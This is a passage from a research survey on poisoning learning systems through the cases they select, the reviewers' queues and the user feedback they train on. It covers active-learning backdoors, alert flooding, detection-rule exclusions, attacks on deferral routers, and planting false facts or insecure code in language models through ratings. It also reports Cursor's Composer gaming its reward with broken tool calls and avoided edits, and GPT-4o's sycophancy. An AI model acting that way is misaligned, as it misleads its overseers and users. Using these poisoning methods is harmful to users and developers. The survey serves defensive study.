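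Zhi and colleagues also tried preparing the images on one model and using them against another. Both the selection rate and the success rate fell to about the level of random selection, even with standard techniques for transferring attacks between models. Two models may be equally accurate but unsure about different images. An outsider without a copy of the model would therefore need another source of information, such as the many queries Double-Cross uses.

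Retraining also limits how long ALA's images remain useful. Those not selected in the first round were seldom selected later, probably because the updated model was less unsure about them. The attacker needs to know the model's state just before a selection, so an old copy may be of little use.

#### Altering images before or after selection

An attacker who could alter images after the system had selected them would not need to influence the selection rule. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared this with altering images while they were still in the pool. The attacker altered 1% or 5% of either the whole pool or each selected batch.

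Altering images after selection gave higher and steadier success rates than altering the pool beforehand on all three image collections. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one trigger's success rate reached about 100% when the attacker altered selected images, but fluctuated between 60% and 100% when the attacker altered the pool. The difference might be larger in practice, because Mendez simulated 15 rounds of 1,500 labels. These covered nearly half of the MNIST pool, so many altered images would have been selected anyway.

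Altering images after selection requires access to the selected batch, which a dishonest labelling contractor might have but an outsider rarely does. Double-Cross and ALA are designed to give some of the same advantage to an attacker who can only add to or alter the pool from which images are selected.

Even an attacker with access to the selected batch may not find enough suitable images. In a correct-label attack, the attacker can add the trigger only to images that belong to the target class. Mendez's traffic-sign collection has 43 classes, so a batch of 1,500 would contain about 35 images of an average class. The attacker was allowed to alter up to 75, but usually could not find that many. The attacks did better on CIFAR-10, where an average class would have about 150 images per batch.

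Another of Mendez's experiments suggests that the images most likely to be selected may work poorly for planting a backdoor. After each selection, the attacker added triggers and wrong labels to the images in the batch that the model was either most or least certain about. In a test of a larger network on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time with the most certain images and less than 10% with the least certain.

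This may not hold when the labels are correct. If a model confidently classifies a picture as a cat but the label is "truck", it can reduce its error by learning to link the trigger to "truck". When the label is "cat", the prediction already matches, so training teaches the model little about the trigger. Images that the model classifies with low confidence may therefore work better in correct-label attacks, though Mendez did not test this.

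### From small images to malware and fraud

These experiments show that an outsider can influence which images people label and, with enough information about the model, use this to plant a backdoor. It is less clear how well the attacks would work on apps, payments or email.

Except for ImageNet and the spoken commands, the tests used small images, mostly about 30 pixels across. An attacker can slightly change every pixel of a photo without changing what it shows, but an altered app still has to run and an altered payment still has to go through. Kloft and Laskov ran into this problem with web requests, where the ideal poisoning point seldom corresponded to a valid request.

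Attackers could get the label they want more easily in those fields. Fraud investigators ask the cardholder whether a payment was genuine. If an attacker makes a harmless payment with their own card, the correct answer is "genuine", however odd the payment looks. The attacker only needs to create a harmless case with the right features, and can do so without hiding anything from the reviewer.

The selection rules in these studies also differ from those of many deployed systems. Double-Cross targeted a rule that selects every input whose margin is below a fixed threshold. When analysts can label only 50 apps a month, the model has to be less certain about the attacker's apps than about nearly everything else submitted that month. ALA succeeded against ranked selection, but the attacker had a full copy of the model. Targeting a fraud team that reviews the highest-risk payments requires a different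 attack, because a payment the model is uncertain about would not be near the top of the team's list.

None of these attacks was tested against rules that select for variety as well as uncertainty. Such a rule might pick one or two of Müller and Böttinger's colliding photos and skip the rest, since the photos' features are nearly identical. Zhi and colleagues think variety-based rules may also be vulnerable to attacks designed for them, but they leave this for future work.

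### Novelty and anomaly

One defence is to remove strange inputs before training. Miller and colleagues argued in 2017 that fairly simple anomaly detection could probably defeat the 2014 attack. They also suggested adding an "unknown" category, so that inputs that fit no existing class would not distort the model of any class.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues were more doubtful. A system uses active learning because its inputs change and it needs to learn about the new ones, but an anomaly detector may flag these too because they differ from the old training data. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), some selection rules deliberately pick the most unusual input because it may belong to a class with no labelled examples yet.

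Chen and colleagues' detector, for example, missed the Mecor malware at first and recovered after simulated analysts labelled some Mecor apps. If a filter had removed those apps from the labelling queue because they looked unusual, the detector would have had no Mecor labels to learn from.

Some attacks leave signs that genuinely new kinds of data would not. In Müller and Böttinger's attack, hundreds of inputs have nearly the same features but carry ten different labels. A new malware family would also form a tight group, but its members would all be malware. An operator could look for groups with nearly identical features and conflicting labels, although the researchers did not test this.

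Double-Cross is harder to distinguish from a real change. Its inputs share an unfamiliar pattern and all have the same correct label, as examples of a new product or a new malware family would. Sending the unusual inputs to reviewers instead of discarding them would let the system keep learning, but it would also give the attacker the labels the attack needs.

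## Cases kept away from reviewers or crowded out of the queue

An attacker can gain by keeping cases out of the training data as well as by putting them in. The Mecor malware benefited this way by accident when one detector never selected it for review.

Crowding takes the least skill. Suppose a filter finds 300 events a day borderline, and reviewers check 100 of them at random. Five of the 300 belong to a new campaign. If the reviews are treated as independent, the chance that reviewers see at least one of the five is

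1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

The attacker then adds 600 harmless borderline events. Reviewers still check 100, but now out of 900, and the chance falls to

1 − (8/9)⁵ ≈ 45%

One label may not improve the filter much, and the chance of getting at least two falls further, from 54% to 10%. The attacker's harmless events also take up about 67 of the day's 100 labels, so the same flood can dilute a region of the stream.

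A flood like this delays discovery more than it prevents it. If the campaign and the flood continue at the same daily rate, the chance that reviewers have seen at least one harmful event reaches 83% after three days. Ranked review is more vulnerable, because if reviewers always take the 100 highest-scoring events, an attacker can keep the campaign out of the queue for as long as they send 100 harmless events that outscore it.

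Operators can group similar events and review one from each group. If the 600 added events form 20 groups, reviewers choose 100 items out of 320, and the chance of catching the campaign rises back to about 85%. The attacker could respond by varying the added events, or by making the campaign resemble them so that one harmless label covers both. Limiting the number of events from each source and reserving some reviews for randomly chosen events would also help.

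### Floods of alerts

In alert flooding, an attacker sends packets that imitate known intrusions, and the intrusion detector raises an alert for each. In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, an unreleased program that automated this attack (*Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2008). According to *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013), the detector may lose alerts or stop working, and the analyst may be unable to tell real attacks from false ones.

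The 2008 paper's defence is a token bucket, which gains tokens at a fixed rate and uses one for each alert it passes on. A short burst gets through, but a long flood soon empties the bucket. Throttling alone could discard the one alert that matters, so the method also looks for connections between alerts that might reveal a larger attack.

Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Two Can Play That Game*, simulated floods of alerts against a staffing system developed with the US Army Research Laboratory. In their model, about 1,919 alerts arrive each hour and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920. A program decides when to call in extra staff, who can inspect another 28,800 alerts over two weeks. The simulated attacker could see the backlog and the defender's remaining budget, and learned by trial and error when to send additional alerts.

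The attacker never pushed the average wait above the centre's four-hour limit when it added 28,800 alerts, but did so in 22% of hours when it added 10% more. The larger number adds only about 5% to the normal number of alerts, but the centre has almost no spare capacity.

The attacker also found a weakness in how the centre called in extra analysts. Each one had to work for at least 15 minutes, long enough to inspect 60 alerts. The attacker sent alerts in batches of 30, which made the centre use up its budget too quickly, and waits exceeded four hours in 12% of hours. Shah and colleagues then retrained the staffing program against this attack. The retrained program let a somewhat larger backlog build up before calling in extra analysts, and kept waits under two hours 95% of the time. Further searches found no other harmful attack.

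In a simpler defence, the centre pays for just enough extra inspections to remove the excess whenever the backlog exceeds a chosen limit. A proof shows that this very probably keeps the backlog within the limit if regular staffing is steady and the attacker has no more extra alerts than the centre has extra inspections. If the attacker's extra alerts outnumber the centre's extra inspections by more than 4,800, no staffing policy can reliably prevent long waits.

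These results concern delay. The model assumes that analysts spend the same time on every alert and eventually reach them all, and it does not measure their accuracy. But a filter that retrains every evening has to do so without labels for the alerts still in the queue. Few defences take analysts' time into account. Of the 11 systems compared in *After the Breach* (2024), five prioritised alerts and only one treated analysts' time as a parameter.

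*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models attention as well as queues. In its example, an attacker makes repeated failed logins to a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The logins trigger so many alerts that operators respond too late to the temperature readings. The defence makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that operators can finish examining the others, and it learns from the operators' results which categories to play down. In simulations, it reduced the risk by up to 20%. The simulated operators' behaviour was based on psychological theory, not on measurements of people under attack. If a system also learned from these operators' labels, the less noticeable categories would presumably get fewer labels, and an attacker would have a reason to use them.

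### How load affects reviewers' accuracy

Security companies often say that false alarms exhaust analysts and let attacks through. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* reports such complaints from a survey by Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, and puts the average at 3,832 alerts a day. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that false alarms were common but attributed most to unusual behaviour with a legitimate explanation. Both sources record what people think of their tools, but neither measures missed attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, noted that research on excessive alerts had relied on user studies and lacked quantitative evidence.

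*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which 24 volunteers had to watch a display of network addresses for 40 minutes and press a key when two entries matched. The display updated either eight or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of updates contained a match.

| Updates per minute | Matches found when 20% of updates had one | Matches found when 5% did |
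|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89% | 89% |
| 16 | 77% | 56% |

Doubling the speed clearly reduced detection. Rarity seemed to matter mainly at the higher speed, though with six people in each group this interaction fell just short of statistical significance. Detection also dropped from about 80% in the first ten minutes to 69% in the last ten. Unlike the volunteers, many analysts can set their own pace, but real attacks are also much rarer than one event in 20.

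*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) varied the proportion of false alarms instead of the speed. Participants, recruited mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university, judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. For 25 participants, half the alarms were false, and for another 26, 86% were false. The median share of escalated alarms that were real was 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second.

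The share would have fallen to about 0.39 even if the second group had judged individual alarms exactly as well as the first, because there were fewer real attacks to find. Both groups judged about 75% of alarms correctly, and the experiment found no significant difference in the share of real attacks they caught.

The difference in speed is more informative. Participants averaged 15.6 seconds per alarm when half the alarms were false and 21.4 seconds when 86% were. If a flood slowed reviewers as much, a team that normally checks 100 events would check about 73 in the same time. In the crowding example, the chance of seeing the campaign would fall from 45% to about 34%.

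An attacker can hide a campaign by flooding the review queue with harmless events, even if reviewers label every case they see correctly. But if a hurried reviewer dismisses a harmful event, the attack also adds a wrong label to the training data, even though the attacker has no control over the reviewer.

### Exclusions that outlast the flood

Analysts who see too many false alarms from a detection rule often add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular circumstance. Events that match the exclusion no longer raise an alert, so they never reach a reviewer through that rule.

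Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced these decisions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. The temptation to exclude is easy to understand, since one operations centre they cite received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same method of attack as when others did.

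Some exclusions are much easier to exploit than others. One rule detects programs that read the memory where Windows keeps login credentials. In 2021, a maintainer excluded a Windows program from this rule by its full path in a protected system folder, where an attacker would need special privileges to put a file. But an attacker can satisfy 64.1% of path-based exclusions by giving an ordinary program the right filename.

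An attacker could try to create a blind spot by triggering harmless alerts until somebody adds an exclusion to silence them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied ordinary maintenance, so their figures do not show that attackers do this, only that such a blind spot would probably last. The researchers recommend ranking exclusions for review by how broad they are and whether an unprivileged program can satisfy them. Operators could also give each exclusion an expiry date, since exclusions are easy to add and nobody has the job of removing them.

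### Models that learn when to ask

In learning to defer, a model learns when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to an expert, who may be a person or another model. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.05 for consulting the expert. If the model is wrong on 20% of cases of a certain kind and the expert on 10%, the average penalty is 0.15 for deferring and 0.20 for deciding alone, so the model should defer.

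In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked systems whose developers first train the main model and experts, then train a separate router to choose between them. Small changes to an input can alter the router's scores and send the case to the wrong model or expert. The attacker can try to make the overall choice as bad as possible (an untargeted attack) or send the case to a particular expert (a targeted attack). That expert might be one who performs badly, or a partner who earns a fee for each case. Sending many cases to one expert could also overload them.

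*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to systems that learn to predict and to defer at the same time. In these systems, one small change can corrupt the prediction, the routing or both.

The table compares the accuracy of whole systems with standard and robust training. CIFAR-100 contains small photos in 100 classes, and DermaMNIST contains images of skin lesions.

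| Test | Training | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two-stage | Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, two-stage | Robust | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one-stage | Standard | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one-stage | Robust | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| DermaMNIST, one-stage | Standard | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| DermaMNIST, one-stage | Robust | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |

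In the CIFAR-100 test, the targeted attack sent cases to an expert who knew only a few of the classes. In the one-stage tests, the target was a random outcome, either one of CIFAR-10's ten classes or one of the system's three experts. Most targets were therefore classes, so the figures reflect forced predictions more than misrouting.

Robust training lowers accuracy when there is no attack, by as much as seven percentage points on CIFAR-10. The reduction was smaller on a two-stage object-detection task, where the robust system scored 43.9 without an attack and the standard system scored 44.4. Under attack, the robust system's score fell to 39.0 and the standard system's to 9.7.

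The robust method trains the router to keep its preferences steady. For an input x and a possible choice j, it uses the loss

L(x, j) = Φ(r(x)/ρ, j) + ν · max ‖Δ(x′, j) − Δ(x, j)‖

Here r(x) is the router's list of scores, and Φ is an ordinary training loss that is low when the router scores j highest. Δ lists the gaps between j's score and the others. The second term takes the maximum over every altered input x′ within a fixed distance of x, so it penalises gaps that change a lot when the input changes a little. Developers set ρ and ν to balance accuracy and robustness. The method gives choice j more weight when the alternatives would have worse results.

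Montreuil and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the two-stage version. If the main model's average loss is within ε₀ of the best possible and the router's training loss is within ε₁ of its minimum, then with the usual logistic loss, the system's worst-case loss is at most ε₀ + 0.69ε₁ above the best achievable. The guarantee requires a sufficiently flexible router and cases that come independently from a fixed distribution. The theorem applies to a loss that is harder to optimise than the formula above. Because the formula is an upper bound on that loss, the guarantee for the trained system may be looser.

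The guarantee covers small changes to individual inputs, but not a flood of unaltered events, a shift in the mix of cases or a limit on how many cases an expert can take. It also doesn't show how good the best achievable system is.

Robust training also takes a lot of computation. In the one-stage method, the computer searches for a harmful change for each possible outcome. With 13 outcomes and ten search steps for each, Montreuil and colleagues' formula implies about 131 times the computation of ordinary training.

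Both papers measured single decisions by systems that had finished training. In a deployed system that learns from its experts, a misrouted case could also produce a wrong label or no label, and the next version might then route similar cases worse. This damage could build up over many rounds, or correct labels on other cases could repair it. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the system on the labels that result from misrouting, and most routing studies do not do this.

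Capacity limits offer a partial defence against overload. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and Leitão, 2023) presents a bank-fraud dataset with 50 simulated analysts, realistic work limits and 300 test scenarios. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a limit for each expert in each batch of cases. Such limits stop a router from sending everything to one person, but an attacker who uses up the best analyst's quota could still push later cases to weaker analysts or back to the model. An alert model also decides first which cases these experts can see, so a fraud that it scores as safe never reaches the router.

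## Language models retrained on user feedback

When a company retrains a chatbot on its users' ratings, the users choose which answers to rate, and they usually rate answers to their own requests. Anyone with an account can therefore supply both the case and the label, as spammers did when they voted "not spam" on their own mail.

### How reactions become a training signal

The simplest signal is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Coding assistants also record whether a programmer accepts a suggested edit and whether the edit is still in the code later. Follow-up messages can also serve as feedback, since a user who repeats a request was probably dissatisfied with the first answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, trained software agents on whatever happened after each action. A separate judge model reads the user's next message and rates the action good, bad or neutral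 several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward.

Some messages also contain a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge condenses it into a hint. The system then computes how the model would have responded if it had seen the hint, and trains it to respond that way without the hint. A correction gives a hostile user more control than a thumbs-down, because the user can also specify what the model should have done.

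In the systems described here, feedback changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so what one user teaches the model can affect everyone who uses it. Some other agents keep their weights fixed and store written notes instead.

Developers call the usual method preference tuning. It makes a model more likely to give the answers people preferred and less likely to give the ones they rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer typically first trains a reward model to predict people's preferences, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It tracks how far training has changed the probability of each answer:

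r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training started. So r starts at zero and rises as an answer becomes more likely. For each pair of a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(β[r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)])

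The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. The loss starts at about 0.69 and falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

A thumbs-up usually concerns a single answer, with nothing to compare it to. Another method, KTO, handles such ratings with the loss

1 − σ(fβ[r(x, y) − z(x)])

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z(x) measures how far the model's answers to x have already moved from the reference. Neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true or for who rated it.

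### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a programming tool since renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), runs this kind of loop on live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer. The company gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

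In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the method changed three measures for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that the training rewards, so they are better evidence that the loop works as Cursor designed it than that the code is better in ways users don't notice.

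Cursor had already used the method for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. According to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each round of deployment and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Most language model providers instead train on static datasets and release new models every few months. After live training, Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Tab also has an apple-tasting problem, because users can't accept or reject suggestions it withholds.

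A short retraining cycle helps an attacker in one respect, by showing sooner whether the poisoning worked. Someone poisoning Composer could try again the same afternoon, instead of waiting weeks as they would with a monthly update.

### Failures that went unscored

Cursor's model Composer calls tools to do things like read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer therefore never received a negative reward for an invalid call, and it learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail.

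The discarded examples did not directly reward broken calls. A plausible explanation is that valid attempts at a hard task mostly fail, and each failure makes similar valid attempts a little less likely. Other responses must then become more likely, and broken calls were the only bad responses that training did not penalise. On easy tasks, valid attempts usually succeed, so training reinforces them and broken calls stay rare.

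Suppose Composer attempts 60 easy tasks with a 90% success rate and 40 hard ones with a 20% success rate. It completes 54 easy tasks and 8 hard ones, or 62 out of 100. If it instead emits a broken call on every hard task, it completes only the 54 easy ones. But the company scores only the 60 easy tasks, so the success rate in the training data rises from 62% to 90%.

No attacker was involved in Composer's case, where the model's own output changed which cases got labels. In the fraud and malware examples, an outsider did this. Kilbertus and colleagues' overly strict bank also never sees its mistakes, because it turns away the customers who would reveal them. Composer's training went further by pushing the model towards responses that were not scored. An outsider might exploit such a rule without rating anything. If a certain kind of file reliably led to a broken call, Composer's failures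 on those files would not appear in the training data.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. A subtler version then appeared in Composer's editing. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward function did not penalize asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward.

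For a later model, the company added more specific feedback. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains that a single error among hundreds of tool calls has little effect on the final reward. The method therefore inserts a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards what it would have done with that hint. Wang and colleagues use users' corrections in a similar way.

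Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such shortcuts more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This is convincing for a tool call that visibly fails, but complaints offer less protection against faults that users don't see, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works.

### The sycophancy rollback

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, three days after it finished releasing it. It did so because the updated model flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account of the causes.

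OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

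The ratings may all have been honest. A thumbs-up is a correct label for whether the user liked the answer, but it becomes misleading when training treats it as a measure of whether the answer was good for the user. An attacker could exploit this gap, but ordinary users can also widen it without meaning to. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

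The checks before release partly shared the same weakness, since OpenAI's A/B tests measure things like ratings and side-by-side preferences. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

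*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, calling any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its account does not isolate how much of the harm came from the ratings, so the GPT-4o episode is evidence that a feedback signal can skew a large deployed model, but not of how strongly.

### What one user can teach a model

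In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hostile user could exploit ratings. Their attacker chooses the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes the answers. Earlier studies of preference poisoning usually assumed a stronger attacker who could also write the answers.

The attacker uses prompts for which the model is about equally likely to give a true or a false answer, then rewards the false one. An attacker rarely gets the chance to reward a false answer that almost never appears, and rewarding one that almost always appears hardly changes its probability. For a choice between two answers, the expected effect of each attempt is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the false answer, and this is largest when p is one half. Attackers of active learners also seek inputs on which the model is uncertain, but they do so to get those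 inputs selected for labelling.

The constraint on the attacker is weaker than it sounds because many of the prompts contained the wording of the false answer. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47% of the time, while Zephyr-7B included it in 68% of its responses. The researchers tested GPT-5 only on this step and did not retrain it.

In their main experiments, the researchers retrained Zephyr, an open model with about 7 billion weights, using KTO, and they cross-checked the results on Qwen. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, with 10% from the simulated attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. The researchers assembled the attacker's examples and ratings themselves to imitate the records a hostile user would leave.

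To find an upper limit on the attack's effect, researchers first gave the attacker privileged access and put the false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. Attacks by an ordinary user had weaker and less consistent effects.

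| What the user tried to teach | False or insecure option chosen | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 51% or 65%, from 5% | Model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | 80.7%, from 34% | Model kept its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% insecure |

The higher figure for invented animals comes from prompts that also included the question the attacker hoped to influence. General ability again held up, with TinyMMLU scores staying around 60% in the invented-animals test and 70% in the insecure-code test, and rising by about 2% in the false-news test. A company that checked only general ability would probably miss the attack.

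The multiple-choice results overstate how well the attack would work in normal use, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between a truth and a falsehood. When the researchers asked the model what the invented animal was, the attack failed for training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were hostile. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile, the model gave false answers 16% of the time.

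The code result is more worrying. After only 200 hostile examples, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions switched off the check that a program is connecting to the genuine server, as the attacker intended. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it has learned. An insecure setting is also a small change to otherwise normal code.

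The training method also mattered. With DPO, the attack on facts about invented animals reached only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. It is unclear from the paper whether the 11% is a rate or an increase, but either way it is far below KTO's 65%. The researchers call the effects comparable, which seems to overstate the similarity, but the result does show that DPO is also vulnerable.

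### Choosing which preferences to corrupt

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) examines how few labels an attacker needs to change if they can reverse labels in a stored set of comparisons. Ordinary users lack this access, but the mathematics shows what makes some comparisons more valuable to an attacker than others.

One analysis of DPO uses a simplified "log-linear" model, which describes each answer by a fixed list of features. Training reduces the loss by moving the model against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Reversing one label shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker who wants a particular final model therefore has to find a set of label reversals whose shifts add up to the right total.

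Let G be the size of the gradient that the honest data produce at the attacker's desired model. The attacker has to cancel this gradient, and one reversed label can contribute at most 2β. An exact attack therefore needs at least

G / (2β)

reversed labels. If G is 2 and β is 0.1, that means at least ten. The attacker usually needs more, because the shifts rarely point the same way. If all the shifts had the same size and were at right angles to each other, cancelling a gradient ten times that size would take at least 100 labels. In some cases, the paper can prove that no attack within a given budget will succeed.

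In one test on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, researchers took 50 comparisons and set a target that could be reached by reversing seven specific ones. Two search methods found all seven, one in 0.7 seconds and the other in 0.00014 seconds. After retraining with the reversed labels, the model was about 19 times as far from the clean version as from the target. Seven labels is 14% of this small set, and the researchers knew in advance that a solution existed, so the test is better evidence of how fast an attacker can search than of how many reversed labels a large system could withstand.

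The same group then proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). It removes the K comparisons whose reversal would shift training most, where K is the largest number of labels the attacker could have reversed. A softer version gives these comparisons less weight instead. The defender doesn't need to know which labels are false, because reversing a label shifts training by the same amount whichever answer was marked as better.

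For the simplified model, the researchers proved limits on how far the attack can move training, which is also a goal of work on certified reward learning. However, the defence also discards honest comparisons between very different answers, and these can be the most informative comparisons. The guarantee covers reversed labels on existing comparisons but not new conversations that a user adds.

*DPOison-VL* (2026) is closer to the correct-label attacks on image classifiers, because it also depends largely on which cases are chosen. It describes "clean preference" poisoning of models that work with both images and text. The attack has the model generate answers, turns them into candidate comparisons, and keeps those that should do most to reverse the preference the attacker is targeting.

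Training a model to prefer certain answers may not change what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of DPO training pairs were hostile. The models came to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO widens the gap in probability between two answers without directly making the preferred one likely.

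### What carries over from the earlier attacks

An attacker who does the rating avoids many of the earlier obstacles. In Double-Cross, the attacker had to get an image past a selection rule and an honest reviewer. A hostile chatbot user can skip both steps if the company trains on ratings as they arrive.

An attacker's ratings carry extra weight when most users don't leave any. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and honest users rate 1% of them. An attacker who holds 1,000 conversations and rates them all accounts for 0.01% of the conversations but about 1% of the ratings. The company could correct for this by weighting each rating by the inverse of the probability that the conversation would be rated, but only if it knew that probability. Users decide whether to leave a rating, so the company doesn't control the probability, and an attacker can raise their own to 100%.

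The older correct-label attacks become relevant again if paid annotators or a judge model rate conversations from the stream. An attacker would then need conversations in which an honest judge prefers the answer that reinforces unwanted behavior. The sycophancy episode suggests that such conversations exist, at least when the judges are users and the unwanted behavior is agreeing with them.

Some training methods leave much less room for either approach. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a model that learns from rewards computed by fixed rules uses no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. Developers can often check mathematics or code this way. Rules for judging whether advice is sensible or a tone is right are harder to write, so user feedback is most useful for these judgments, but it is also hardest to verify there.

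### Whether honest users dilute an attacker

The evidence is mixed on the common claim that many honest users' ratings will outweigh one attacker's. Hillel and colleagues found that success at planting false financial news depended mainly on the number of hostile examples, not their share. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. But a 2025 analysis by Nika and others, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset.

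*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a third pattern. An earlier benchmark, PoisonBench, found that the effect of poisoned preference data grew log-linearly with its share of the data. If that means each doubling of the share adds about the same amount, diluting an attack tenfold removes a fixed amount of its effect, much less than nine-tenths of it.

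These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the attackers had different goals. Nika and others considered an attacker who wants to force the whole model to a chosen target despite all the honest data. Hillel and colleagues considered one who wants to change answers on a narrow subject, and they suggest that honest ratings about other subjects, like the ones added in their study, hardly counteract the attack. Similarly, only events in the same region of a filter's stream can dilute an attack on that region. If nobody else asks about an invented animal, 200 hostile ratings are the only feedback on it.

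Honest users can't vote down a false claim until the model makes it to them, so even on a popular subject they could push back only after the damage begins. Once an update makes the claim common, people who recognise it as false may vote it down, and a five-hour training cycle could repair the model quickly. This would work better for a false report of a market crash than for insecure code, because the code runs and many programmers would accept it. Hillel and colleagues did not test the effect of users voting down the planted content. Their largest dilution test used 10,000 ordinary examples, far fewer than a service with hundreds of millions of daily requests could collect.

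### What providers say about filtering

Published company policies explain more about privacy than about hostile ratings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out. Even after opting out, if they rate an answer, the company may use the entire conversation. A March 2026 version of the policy excludes business customers' data by default and says the company takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data.

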